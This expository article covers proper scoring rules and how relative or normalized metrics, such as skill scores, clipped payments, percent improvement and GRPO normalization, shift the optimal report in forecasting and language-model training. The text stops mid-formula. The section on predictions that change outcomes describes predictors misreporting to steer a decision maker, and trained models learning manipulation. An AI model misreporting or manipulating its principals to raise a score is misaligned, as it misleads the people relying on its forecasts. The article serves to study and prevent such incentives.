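# How baseline-relative and normalized metrics break the incentive for honest reports in AI training

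## Proper scoring rules and the ways a score is made relative

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasters, contest organisers use them to pick winners, and machine-learning developers use them to compare and train models. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. People often convert the raw score before publishing it, into a percent improvement over a reference forecast, a share of contests won, a rank, or a figure on a scale from 0 to 100. Only some of these conversions keep the incentive for honest reports, and a reader usually cannot tell from the final number whether a given one does.

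This worry is an old one in meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau observed that a forecaster may find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the verification score than to work out the weather. Such a forecaster ends up "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier wanted a scheme that could not encourage this, and proposed the score that now bears his name. The question became practical in 1965, when the Bureau made rain probabilities an official nationwide product (Wilks, *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*). Two years later, Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein published a short note on probability forecasts and hedging. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) credits that note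 for the term "hedging", which means issuing a probability that differs from the one the forecaster believes. Forecasters have an incentive to hedge when doing so improves their expected score.

### The optimal report

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The outcome x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − x)², and lower is better. (Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores were twice as large and ran from 0 to 2.) The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better.

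The forecaster does not know x in advance, but can average over the two outcomes using the belief q. That average is the expected score. For the Brier score it is

E(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and its derivative with respect to the report is

−2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q).

The derivative is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected score is lowest only at p = q. The optimal report is the one that gives the best expected value of a metric for a given belief, and for the Brier score it is the belief itself. Expanding the expected score gives E(p) = q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event and is the expected score of an honest forecaster. Misreporting adds the second term, the squared distance between the report and the belief. This addition is tiny for small distortions (reporting 0.35 on a belief of 0.30 adds 0.0025),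 so a fairly weak incentive elsewhere in a metric can move the optimal report.

The expected log score is also maximized at p = q. It equals q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its derivative, (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report whose 2007 journal version is the standard reference. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery also prove how to build such rules. For a yes-or-no event, any strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many. A forecaster who reports probability p scores G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event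 happens and G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not, and G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p. Choosing G(p) = −p(1 − p) yields the Brier score with its sign reversed. The literature uses both signs for these rules, and the difference is harmless. The doubling in Brier's formula is also harmless, because multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change the optimal report, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

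A metric is incentive compatible if the honest report has the best expected result. Plausible-looking metrics can fail this test, including the absolute error |p − x|, which looks similar to the Brier score. For a forecaster with belief q, its expected value is q + (1 − 2q)p. This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that a forecaster whose belief is under one half does best to report 0, and one whose belief is over one half does best to report 1.

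### A running example

One example is enough to show most of the arithmetic. A forecaster believes that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3, in a place where it rains one day in ten. The baseline, meaning the reference forecast used for comparison, is the long-run frequency of 0.1, which meteorologists call climatology.

| Score and report | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected value at a belief of 0.3 |
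|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, honest report 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Brier score, baseline 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Log score, honest report 0.3 | −1.204 | −0.357 | −0.611 |
| Log score, baseline 0.1 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −0.765 |

The honest report has the better expected value on both scores. Its margin on the Brier score is 0.04, the squared difference between 0.3 and 0.1. Under absolute error, the order reverses. The honest report has an expected error of 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the baseline and 0.30 for a report of 0.

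The honest report has the better expected Brier score. The forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the event won't happen, in which case the baseline scores better by 0.08. If the event does happen, the honest report scores better by 0.32, which is large enough to outweigh the baseline's more likely advantage. A conversion that changes the relative weight of these two gaps can change which report does best.

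### Why this matters for a trained model

Propriety matters even for a model in training, which need not have the motives that words like "honesty" and "hedging" suggest. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue for proper scores "independently of any attempt to influence the behaviour of a forecaster". Propriety is a property of the scoring function, so anyone can check it before seeing data. An improper score can rank a wrong forecast above the distribution that generates the outcomes.

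Waghmare and Ziegel explicitly link proper scores to training. The inequality that defines a proper score compares a report with a belief. If the report is a model's output and the belief is the distribution of the data, the inequality implies that the average score is best when the model matches the data. For a model that takes an input, the belief is the probability of the outcome given that input. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood is the special case that uses the log score. It includes the usual pretraining loss of a language model, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token. An optimizer moves a model's outputs toward the optimal report for the metric it is given, so the model learns a distorted probability if that is the optimal report.

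Gneiting and Raftery give an example that involves no deceit. They took 16,015 records of 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each with five runs of a weather model. They turned each set of runs into a bell-shaped forecast centered on the average, with a width equal to the spread of the runs times a factor r. The runs were too close together. The typical error of their average was 1.55 times their typical spread, so a sensible r should be above 1. Gneiting and Raftery then tuned r to get the best result on each of several scores. Four proper scores led to values between 1.62 and 2.41. Two improper ones, both of which meteorologists or statisticians had found intuitive, led to 0.05 and 0.02. Those values produce forecasts of near certainty, even though the original runs already understated the uncertainty.

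Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely, gives a similar result through the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and stated confidence has no effect. With this reward, the model was right 63.0 percent of the time, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.37. The two figures add up to one, as they would if a model claimed full confidence in every answer. Damani and colleagues then subtracted the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from the reward. Calibration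 error fell to 0.03, and accuracy stayed about the same, at 62.1 percent.

The choice of proper score mattered there because the model picks an answer as well as a confidence. With the Brier term, an answer with probability p of being right, given with honest confidence p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the answer most likely to be right is still the best one to give. The log score doesn't guarantee this, as Damani and colleagues note. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would earn about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. A reward can therefore make it optimal to report an honest probability and still create bad incentives for the rest of the output.

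A metric can also shape a model without being part of the loss or the reward. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and use a score on held-out data to decide which one to keep. Ahmadian (2026) stresses in *Minimal Superior Penalties* that this validation metric determines which model ships. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) recounts an earlier observation that log loss tends to overfit sooner than accuracy does, so someone who stops by accuracy may keep a later checkpoint, with worse probabilities, than someone who stops by log loss. Selection presumably has a weaker effect than training, since it can only choose among the checkpoints that training produced, but it also favors models that score well on the metric.

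A strictly proper score determines which report is optimal, but it does not guarantee that a finite training run will reach it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of one language model on 7,076 questions about news events, each with a different strictly proper score as the reward. The optimal report was the same for all five. On 965 new questions, however, calibration error ranged from 0.043 for the copy trained on the log score to 0.095 for one trained on a rule that concentrates on probabilities near one half. All five improved on the untrained model, which had a calibration error of 0.110, and all five also had better Brier scores. The main comparison used a single training run per score, so the smaller differences among the five may be due to chance.

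### How scores become relative

People have decent reasons not to report only raw proper scores, though that would be simplest. The most serious is that questions differ in difficulty. A Brier score of 0.05 is poor for a forecaster in a desert where it almost never rains and excellent for one where the weather is changeable. Gneiting and Raftery say atmospheric scientists devised relative scores because predictability varies across places and seasons. Scores can also have different units, and a squared probability error can't sensibly be averaged with an error in degrees. Finally, raw scores are hard to interpret. Leading entries on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark have raw scores of 0.086 and 0.103, which mean little to an outsider. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduces the Brier Index to address this. According to Epoch AI,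 a research group that republishes the results, ForecastBench now uses a version of the index adjusted for difficulty, on which 50 percent corresponds to an uninformed guess and 100 percent is perfect.

Subtracting a baseline is the most direct way to make a score relative. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses log scores, which are never positive for yes-or-no questions. Its *Scores FAQ* says users found this unintuitive. The site therefore shows a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a flat prior, and a Peer score, which compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. Metaculus recommends the Peer score for comparing people who did not answer the same questions.

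A skill score divides the forecast's error score by the baseline's and subtracts the ratio from 1, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and one that only matches the baseline scores 0. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.21 against a baseline's 0.25 has a skill of 16 percent, which is easier to explain than either Brier score. Dividing on each question separately and dividing once for a whole test set give different metrics with different optimal reports.

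Counting wins or ranks discards the size of the margin. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one forecast or answer beats another. It needs no common unit, which makes it attractive for combining results from unlike tasks. A contest that pays its prize to the top finisher needs no common unit either.

Dividing scores by a group's spread is mostly done in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division keeps learning signals similar in size across prompts, whether their rewards vary a lot or a little. Turtel and colleagues kept the subtraction but left out the division, because it would make the scale of each forecast's reward depend on which other forecasts the model sampled. *AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains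 language models to forecast, proves that the division can distort the report that a proper score elicits.

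## Subtracting a baseline's score

One short rule shows that subtracting a baseline's score keeps the incentive for honest reports, and the same rule decides most of the harder cases. Let S be a strictly proper score for which higher is better, and let the published metric be

M = a·S + h.

M is strictly proper as well, provided that a is a positive constant and h does not depend on the forecaster's own report.

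To prove this, suppose a forecaster with belief q reports p. The forecaster's expected value of M is a·E[S(p, X)] + E[h], where X is the outcome. E[h] is the same for every p, so it doesn't affect which report is best. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change which p maximizes E[S(p, X)] either. Since q is the only best report under S, it is also the only best report under M.

*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) states the version in which h depends only on the outcome. The proof also works when h contains other people's forecasts or a price that nobody knows yet. h may even be correlated with the outcome, because the average of a sum is still the sum of the averages. The condition on a is stricter. If a takes one value when it rains and another when it stays dry, it can't be factored out of the average, and the optimal report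 generally changes.

In the running example, the gain is the baseline's Brier score minus the forecaster's. With a belief of 0.3 and a baseline of 0.1, a report of p has an expected gain of 0.04 − (p − 0.3)², which is highest at the honest report, p = 0.3. A forecaster who reports 0.4 still expects to beat the baseline, but by less. Under the log score, the honest report has an expected gain of 0.154.

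### Other people as the baseline

Kilgour and Gerchak's (2004) competitive scoring rule uses the other forecasters as the baseline. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule as one that pays each forecaster their own proper score minus the average score of everyone else. The payments sum to zero, so the organizer needs no budget.

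Suppose two competitors report 0.1 and 0.5 on the same rain question, and the forecaster reports 0.3. With Brier scores, the forecaster finishes 0.04 ahead of the others' average whether or not it rains. The competitor at 0.1 loses 0.44 if it rains and gains 0.16 if it doesn't, while the one at 0.5 gains 0.40 if it rains and loses 0.20 if it doesn't. The forecaster's sure gain comes from the spread of the other two reports, because the average of their squared errors is larger than the squared error of their average report. A positive competitive score can therefore reflect disagreement among the competitors as much as special knowledge. The incentive to report honestly is unaffected, because the forecaster's own report does not change the spread of the others.

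Robin Hanson's market scoring rule applies the subtraction to each trade in sequence. A market on whether it will rain opens at some probability, which anyone may change. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the probability they set minus the score of the one they replaced. With the log score, a trader who moves the price from 0.1 to 0.3 receives log 3 = 1.10 if it rains and log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 if it does not. A second trader who moves it from 0.3 to 0.5 receives 0.51 or −0.34. When these payments are added, the scores of the intermediate prices cancel, so the sponsor pays only the last price's score minus the opening price's score. With an opening price of 0.1, the sponsor pays at most −log 0.1, about 2.30.

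The rule covers a trader who trades once. If a trader plans to return, the later trade will be scored against a price that other people may have set in response to the first trade. The subtracted term then depends on the trader's own earlier report, so misleading the others first can raise the trader's total score.

*AlphaBet* measures its language models against a crowd in the same way. Information Alpha is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, minus the logarithm of the probability the crowd gave it. On 230 events from spring 2026, the model averaged −0.726 before forecasting training, and the best trained version averaged −0.399. This means the model typically gave the actual outcome about 48 percent of the crowd's probability before training and about 67 percent after. None of the models compared had a positive average. The untrained model beat a uniform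 guess on the Brier score, 0.731 to 0.771, but only tied it on Information Alpha, presumably because the log score penalizes confident misses more.

*AlphaBet* uses Information Alpha only for evaluation. As a training reward, it would have the same optimal report as the plain log score, because the model cannot change the crowd's forecast. With mean-centered rewards, the crowd term would cancel, because it is the same for every answer to a given question.

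### Metaculus and ForecastBench

The Peer score on Metaculus is a competitive scoring rule built on the log score, with a = 100. It passes the test on a single question at a single moment, as long as a forecaster's report does not affect other people's forecasts.

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the scheduled life of a question and counts any days after an early resolution as zeros, which fixes the weight of each day in advance. A question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, for example, can resolve early only as a yes. If Metaculus averaged only over the days until resolution, each early day would carry more weight after a yes than after a no, and the multiplier a would depend on the outcome. Forecasters could then profit by starting near 100 percent and lowering their forecasts later. Counting the remaining days as zeros prevents this, but it can leave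 a correct forecaster with a puzzlingly small score.

Under this rule, the honest report is the best one for anyone who answers, but some forecasters have a reason not to answer. Metaculus gives zero for a skipped question, so a forecaster who expects to do worse than the others may be better off skipping it.

ForecastBench has to compare entrants who answered different questions, so it adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). For questions taken from prediction markets, difficulty is the market's Brier score. For questions generated from databases, difficulty comes from a regression that estimates one constant per question and one per forecaster.

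*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traced the current calculation through the benchmark's public code. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the program subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from each forecast's squared error. It averages the results, adds a constant C, takes the square root, subtracts that from 1 and multiplies by 100. In August 2026, C was 0.0769. The superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, had an adjusted score of −0.0173, so their index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6.

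The first subtraction passes the test unless an entrant moves the market price. The regression is a little less clean because its data include the forecaster's own score. In the simplest case, where difficulty is the average score of all n forecasters, subtracting it leaves the forecaster's own score with a weight of 1 − 1/n, which is still a positive constant.

Taking the square root of the Brier score makes it no longer strictly proper. The Forecasting Research Institute at first wrote that its Brier Index, which uses the square root, was strictly proper because it always ranks averages in the same order as the Brier score. Two readers objected, and the institute published a correction in March 2026. On a single question, the square root turns the Brier score into absolute error, which rewards reports of 0 or 1. The effect weakens with more questions. If a forecaster believes 0.7 on each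 of two independent questions, reporting 1 on both still gives the best expected index. With three such questions, the best report is about 0.87. The institute calculated that with ten it is very close to 0.7, and ForecastBench tests each model on hundreds. The distortion is therefore small in practice, and the ranking is unchanged because the program takes the root only after averaging.

Dominus points out a different side effect. The constant C follows the average difficulty of the question pool, which rose by 36.9 percent in four months. Over that time, the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points, although their forecasts and adjusted score did not change.

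Subtracting the market's score also gives the scale a natural zero, the score of an entrant that submits the market price. This is useful because the prompts on the main leaderboard include a market price, which is ten days old by the due date. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given. According to Dominus, 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the due-date price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

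A score that rewards honest reports can still compare entrants unfairly. Dominus estimates that when the market's Brier score on a question is higher by 0.1, the average forecaster's is higher by only about 0.07. Entrants with harder questions therefore tend to look better against the market. Adjusting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

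### Payments that ignore losses

Paying forecasters for positive gains and treating negative ones as zero removes the incentive to report honestly. Organizers are tempted to do this because they rarely want to collect money from forecasters who did badly. The table shows the gain in Brier score over the baseline of 0.1 for the running example.

| Report | Gain if it rains | Gain if it does not | Expected gain | Expected payment if losses count as zero |
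|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.19 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.99 | −0.45 | 0.243 |

A forecaster who believes there is a 30 percent chance of rain now does best to report certain rain. The baseline's score is already nearly perfect on dry days, so the forecaster can gain almost nothing on them, and false alarms are no longer penalized. Even a forecaster who thinks rain is less likely than usual, say 5 percent, should report 1. The expected score is 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.041, compared with 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.010 for a report of 0. Reporting 0 is better only when the forecaster believes the chance of rain is below about 1.2 percent.

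Clipping a total over many questions does less harm than clipping each question's score. A Metaculus tournament adds up each forecaster's Peer scores and divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of the total, with nothing for a negative total. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. The expected square of a total T is (E[T])² + Var(T). For a forecaster with a real edge, the first term grows with the square of the number of questions and the second only in proportion to it, so over many questions the expected prize depends mainly on the expected total. For someone who expects to finish near zero, the variance makes up most of the expected prize, and forecasts bolder than their beliefs can raise it. Before March 2024, Metaculus based prizes on the exponential of the total, which is a much steeper curve.

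### Forecasters who would learn from each other

Kilgour and Gerchak proved their result for forecasters who treat the other reports as fixed numbers. Witkowski and colleagues object that this is unrealistic. If the other forecasters have information of their own, their reports are correlated with the outcome, and a forecaster who saw those reports would revise their own estimate. A metric should make honesty optimal in that case too.

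Subtracting a baseline's score preserves the incentive for honest reports. The proof of the rule allows the subtracted score to be correlated with the outcome, and Witkowski and colleagues use this to set the odds in a prize lottery. Multiplying a score by a factor that depends on the other reports can remove the incentive. Their simplest case pays a forecaster a Brier-type score times a colleague's reported probability. If the forecaster believes that the colleague always knows the answer and reports 0 or 1 accordingly, the forecaster expects no payment when the event does not happen, so the best report is 1 however likely the forecaster thinks the event is.

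A less extreme example has four forecasters and an event with a prior probability of one half. The first sees a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and the other three see signals that are right 70 percent of the time. The mechanism belongs to a family that Lambert and co-authors proposed in 2008. It compares forecasters in pairs by the difference in their Brier scores and multiplies each comparison by a factor that rises with the reports of the other two forecasters. A forecaster who treats those reports as fixed sees a constant multiplier, so honesty looks optimal.

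Now suppose the first forecaster's signal favors the event, which puts their belief at 0.8. If the event is going to happen, the other forecasters will probably have seen favorable signals too, and their honest reports will be high. The expected multiplier is 0.6 if the event happens and 0.448 if it does not. A mistake in the first case costs more, so the optimal report moves toward the event:

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.448) = 0.843.

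The forecaster does not need to work this out. As Witkowski and colleagues remark, reporting slightly more than one's belief is enough to gain.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In the cases so far, subtracting a baseline's score has not changed the optimal report. It can change the predictor's incentives when a prediction affects the outcome, as an inflation forecast does when it changes how people spend. The literature calls this performative prediction. If an event has probability q, an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. A predictor that can influence the outcome therefore scores better by making it more predictable.

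In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) considers a decision maker who asks what would happen under each available action and then picks one. This removes the original problem, because the prediction changes events through the decision maker's choice of action, which each question holds fixed. But it creates another problem, because a predictor can misreport to influence that choice. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm (2010), a good outcome has probability 0.5 under the first action and 0.25 under the second. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker chooses the first action, and the predictor's expected log score is −0.693. If the predictor claims that the first action has only a 0.2 chance of a good outcome, the decision maker chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.562.

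Subtracting a fixed baseline does not help. Against a flat prediction of 50 percent, the honest gain is 0 under the first action and 0.131 under the second, so the preference for the second action is as strong as before. Hudson instead subtracts the score of a competitor. Two or more predictors each receive their own score minus the others' average, and the decision maker judges each action by its most favorable prediction. If one predictor claims 0.2 for the first action while the other reports 0.5, the decision maker still takes the first action, and the predictor who made the false report loses 0.223 in expectation. If both claim 0.2, the decision maker takes the second action, but both predictors score zero, and either could earn 0.223 in expectation by reporting 0.5 instead.

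The affine rule doesn't cover this case, because a predictor's report can change the action and with it the competitor's score, so the subtracted term depends on the report. This dependence is helpful because a more predictable outcome raises both scores equally and the gain cancels. Making the world harder to predict likewise hurts all competitors equally, as a reply in the discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* explains.

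Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they most prefer and all predictors report honestly about it. Predictions about rejected actions don't affect the score, so predictors have little reason to make them accurate, though they gain nothing by lying. In a toy environment, training on the zero-sum objective improved the predictions and the decision maker's results, and could remove manipulation a model had already learned.

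The proof's weakest point is its assumption that every predictor knows the true probabilities under every action. A predictor that knows more than its rival about one action expects a larger margin if that action is taken, so it again has a reason to steer toward it. Two copies of the same model would have similar knowledge, but the theorem does not establish how small the gap in knowledge must be for the result to hold. Hudson also assumes equilibrium play, which trained models may not reach.

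Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a rival method that needs only one expert, who chooses the action and receives a reward proportional to how good the outcome is. Hudson objects that this requires the decision maker to specify what they value, which is often difficult. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the decision maker only has to judge the one outcome that occurred. Under Hudson's mechanism, they have to compare whole probability distributions, which may be harder and leaves more room for a misleading presentation.

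Finally, the cancellation applies only to influence through the decision maker's choice. A predictor that can also act on the world directly could bring about an outcome that only it had predicted. Doing so would raise its own score and lower its competitor's, so zero-sum scoring would reward it.

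## Dividing by a baseline's score on each question

Instead of subtracting a baseline's score, an evaluator can compute the percent improvement over the baseline on every question and then average the percentages. Let L(p, x) be the forecaster's error score for a report p when the outcome is x, and let B(x) be the baseline's error score on the same question. The metric is the average of

1 − L(p, x) / B(x).

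Dividing by the baseline's score breaks the rule for subtracted baselines, which required the forecaster's score to have a constant multiplier. Here the multiplier is 1/B(x), which usually differs between a wet day and a dry one because the baseline's error does.

### The tilted belief

Suppose the forecaster gives probability q(x) to each outcome x. The expected improvement is

1 − Σ q(x) L(p, x) / B(x),

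where the sum runs over the outcomes. Now define

W = Σ q(x) / B(x) and t(x) = q(x) / (B(x) · W).

The numbers t(x) are never negative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution. Substituting them gives an expected improvement of

1 − W · Σ t(x) L(p, x).

The last sum is the expected error score of a forecaster whose belief is t. Since L is strictly proper, the sum is lowest only when the report equals t. W does not depend on the report, so the optimal report is the tilted belief t. To get t, we divide each outcome's probability by the baseline's error under that outcome, then rescale the results to sum to one.

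For a yes-or-no event, to get the best expected score, the forecaster multiplies the odds they believe in by B(0)/B(1). With Brier scores and a baseline probability b, that factor is (b/(1 − b))². An outcome with a high baseline probability has a small B, and so gets a large weight. The metric therefore pushes reports toward that outcome, often well past the baseline probability.

### The running example

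In the running example, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3, and the baseline forecast is 0.1. The baseline's Brier score is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it does not. Dividing each of the forecaster's probabilities by the baseline's score for that outcome gives weights of 0.3/0.81 = 0.37 for rain and 0.7/0.01 = 70 for no rain. The optimal report is therefore 0.37/70.37, or about 0.005.

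| Report | Improvement if it rains | Improvement if it does not | Expected improvement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest) | 39.5% | −800% | −548% | 0.210 |
| 0.1 (baseline) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.250 |
| 0.005 (optimal) | −22% | 99.7% | 63.2% | 0.297 |
| 0 | −23% | 100% | 63.0% | 0.300 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected Brier score in the table but by far the worst expected improvement. On a dry day, their squared error is 0.09, nine times the baseline's 0.01, which the metric records as a loss of 800 percent. A few wet days cannot make up for this, because no forecast can gain more than 100 percent on a question. The distorted report has a worse expected Brier score than the baseline, but under the metric it appears to remove almost two thirds of the baseline's error.

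A forecaster who knows nothing beyond climatology can also gain by misreporting. If they believe the chance of rain is 0.1, their optimal report is about 0.0014, and the expected improvement is 88 percent. A report of 0.3 would be optimal only for someone who believed the chance of rain was about 0.97.

Adding questions doesn't reduce this distortion, because each question's score is divided by the baseline's before the scores are averaged. A larger test set only brings the average closer to its distorted expected value. By contrast, the distortion from taking the square root of an average Brier score fades as the number of questions grows.

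The log score behaves the same way. With the sign reversed to make it an error score, the baseline scores 2.303 if it rains and 0.105 if it does not. The weighted probabilities are 0.130 and 6.64, so the optimal report is about 0.019. The expected improvement is 36 percent for that report and −153 percent for the honest one. Yet the optimal report's expected log score is −1.199, much worse than the baseline's −0.765.

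With a baseline of 0.5, the honest report is optimal, because the baseline's Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens and the divisor is therefore constant. For a belief of 0.3, the honest report has an expected improvement of 16 percent. The same holds for the log score, where the divisor is always 0.693. Someone who tested the metric with a baseline of 0.5 would therefore find no problem, and could then introduce one by switching to a better-informed baseline. Even a baseline of 0.4 lowers the optimal report for a belief of 0.3 to 0.16.

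### Weights that depend on the outcome

Percent improvement is a special case of multiplying a proper score by a weight w(x) that depends on the outcome. The weighted score is improper unless the weight is constant, and the optimal report is the belief times the weight, rescaled. Setting w(x) = 1/B(x) gives the tilted belief above. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) state the general theorem in *Properization* and credit it to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011).

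The theorem grew out of a concern with extreme events. After a financial crash or a flood, people judge forecasters by how they did on that event, which gives disasters a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. The tilted belief is then the forecaster's belief conditional on a disaster, and the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated this with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew the true distribution of each outcome. Another, the "extremist", shifted that distribution upward by 2.5 times the overall standard deviation of the outcomes. Across all cases, the well-informed forecaster had an average negative log score of 1.22, against 5.90 for the extremist (lower is better). On the largest 5 percent of outcomes alone, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30.

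The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues gave the well-informed forecaster precise enough information, that forecaster won on the extreme cases too. They also tested scores designed to emphasize extremes while staying proper. One, the censored likelihood score, is the log score when the outcome is above a threshold. When the outcome is below it, the penalty depends only on the total probability the forecaster placed above the threshold, and increases with that probability. The extremist came last again under that score. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) extends such weighted scores to several quantities at once, because disasters often result from moderate events that coincide.

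### Percentage errors

Businesses that forecast sales or costs usually issue a single number instead of a probability, and many judge it by its percentage error, |forecast − actual| / actual, where the divisor is the outcome itself. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proves a version of the tilting theorem for single-number forecasts. A forecaster minimizes expected absolute error by reporting the median of their belief, but minimizes expected absolute percentage error by reporting the median of a tilted belief, in which each value's probability is divided by the value. This tilt gives small values more weight and lowers the forecast.

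Suppose a shop thinks that demand for a product is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 200. The median is 100. Dividing each probability by the corresponding demand and rescaling gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the median of that distribution is 50. A forecast of 50 has an expected percentage error of 42 percent, while a forecast of 100 has one of 50 percent. If the percentage errors are squared, the forecast with the lowest expected error is about 67, still well below the mean of the shop's belief, which is about 117.

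Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price to show how large this effect can be. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day. A "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day, and an "optimist" forecast 5. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist's average percentage error was about one eighteenth of the statistician's. A forecast of practically zero did even better, with an error of 100 percent, because a forecast that is too low can never be off by more than 100 percent. Dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome reversed the bias, and the optimist scored best. The statistician had the lowest squared error.

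These measures are common. Gneiting collects three surveys from between 1995 and 2007 in which 44 to 52 percent of respondents in businesses and organizations used absolute percentage error. Jose's *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* (2017) found the expected bias in real data on stock-price forecasts. Methods for combining analysts' forecasts generally did better on percentage errors if they always gave estimates below the mean or median, while those that gave higher estimates did better when the error was divided by the forecast.

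Forecasting researchers have also divided by a baseline's error directly. Armstrong and Collopy's *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (1992) proposes the relative absolute error, whose baseline is a "random walk" forecast that repeats the last observed value. If the model forecasts 120, the random walk 105 and the actual value is 115, the ratio is 5/10, or 0.5. If a model were scored by a plain average of these ratios, its best report could be the baseline itself. When the outcome varies continuously and may fall arbitrarily close to the last value, the ratio for any other forecast can become so large that its expected value is infinite, while copying the random walk always gives a ratio of 1.

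Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* reports that Armstrong and Collopy favored the median and the geometric mean of the ratios over the plain average, and that M3, a large forecasting competition, later used the median. With the geometric mean, the baseline's error does not affect the optimal report, because the logarithm of each ratio is the log of the forecaster's error minus the log of the baseline's. But the geometric mean does not fix the percent improvement in Brier scores. A forecaster who reports 0 and is right on one question has a ratio of zero there, which makes the geometric mean zero whatever happens on the other questions, so the best reports are 0 and 1.

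### A training reward based on percent improvement

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trained language models on a reward of this type. The model read a summary of a novel so far and wrote a plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the original model then computed the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so lower values mean the text was easier to predict. The reward depended on the percent by which the plan reduced perplexity. The divisor, the perplexity without the plan, depends on which chapter the novelist wrote, so it is a baseline error of the kind that tilts beliefs.

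The effect depends on the length of the text. Suppose first that the text to be predicted is a single token. Perplexity is then one over the token's probability, and minimizing the expected ratio leads to probabilities proportional to √(q·b), where q is the belief and b the baseline's probability. With a belief of 0.3 and a baseline of 0.1, the optimal report is about 0.18. (Perplexity is not a proper score even without the division, which is why this differs from the earlier tilting formula.) If all candidate texts have n tokens, the optimal probability of a whole text is proportional to

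q^(n/(n+1)) · b^(1/(n+1)).

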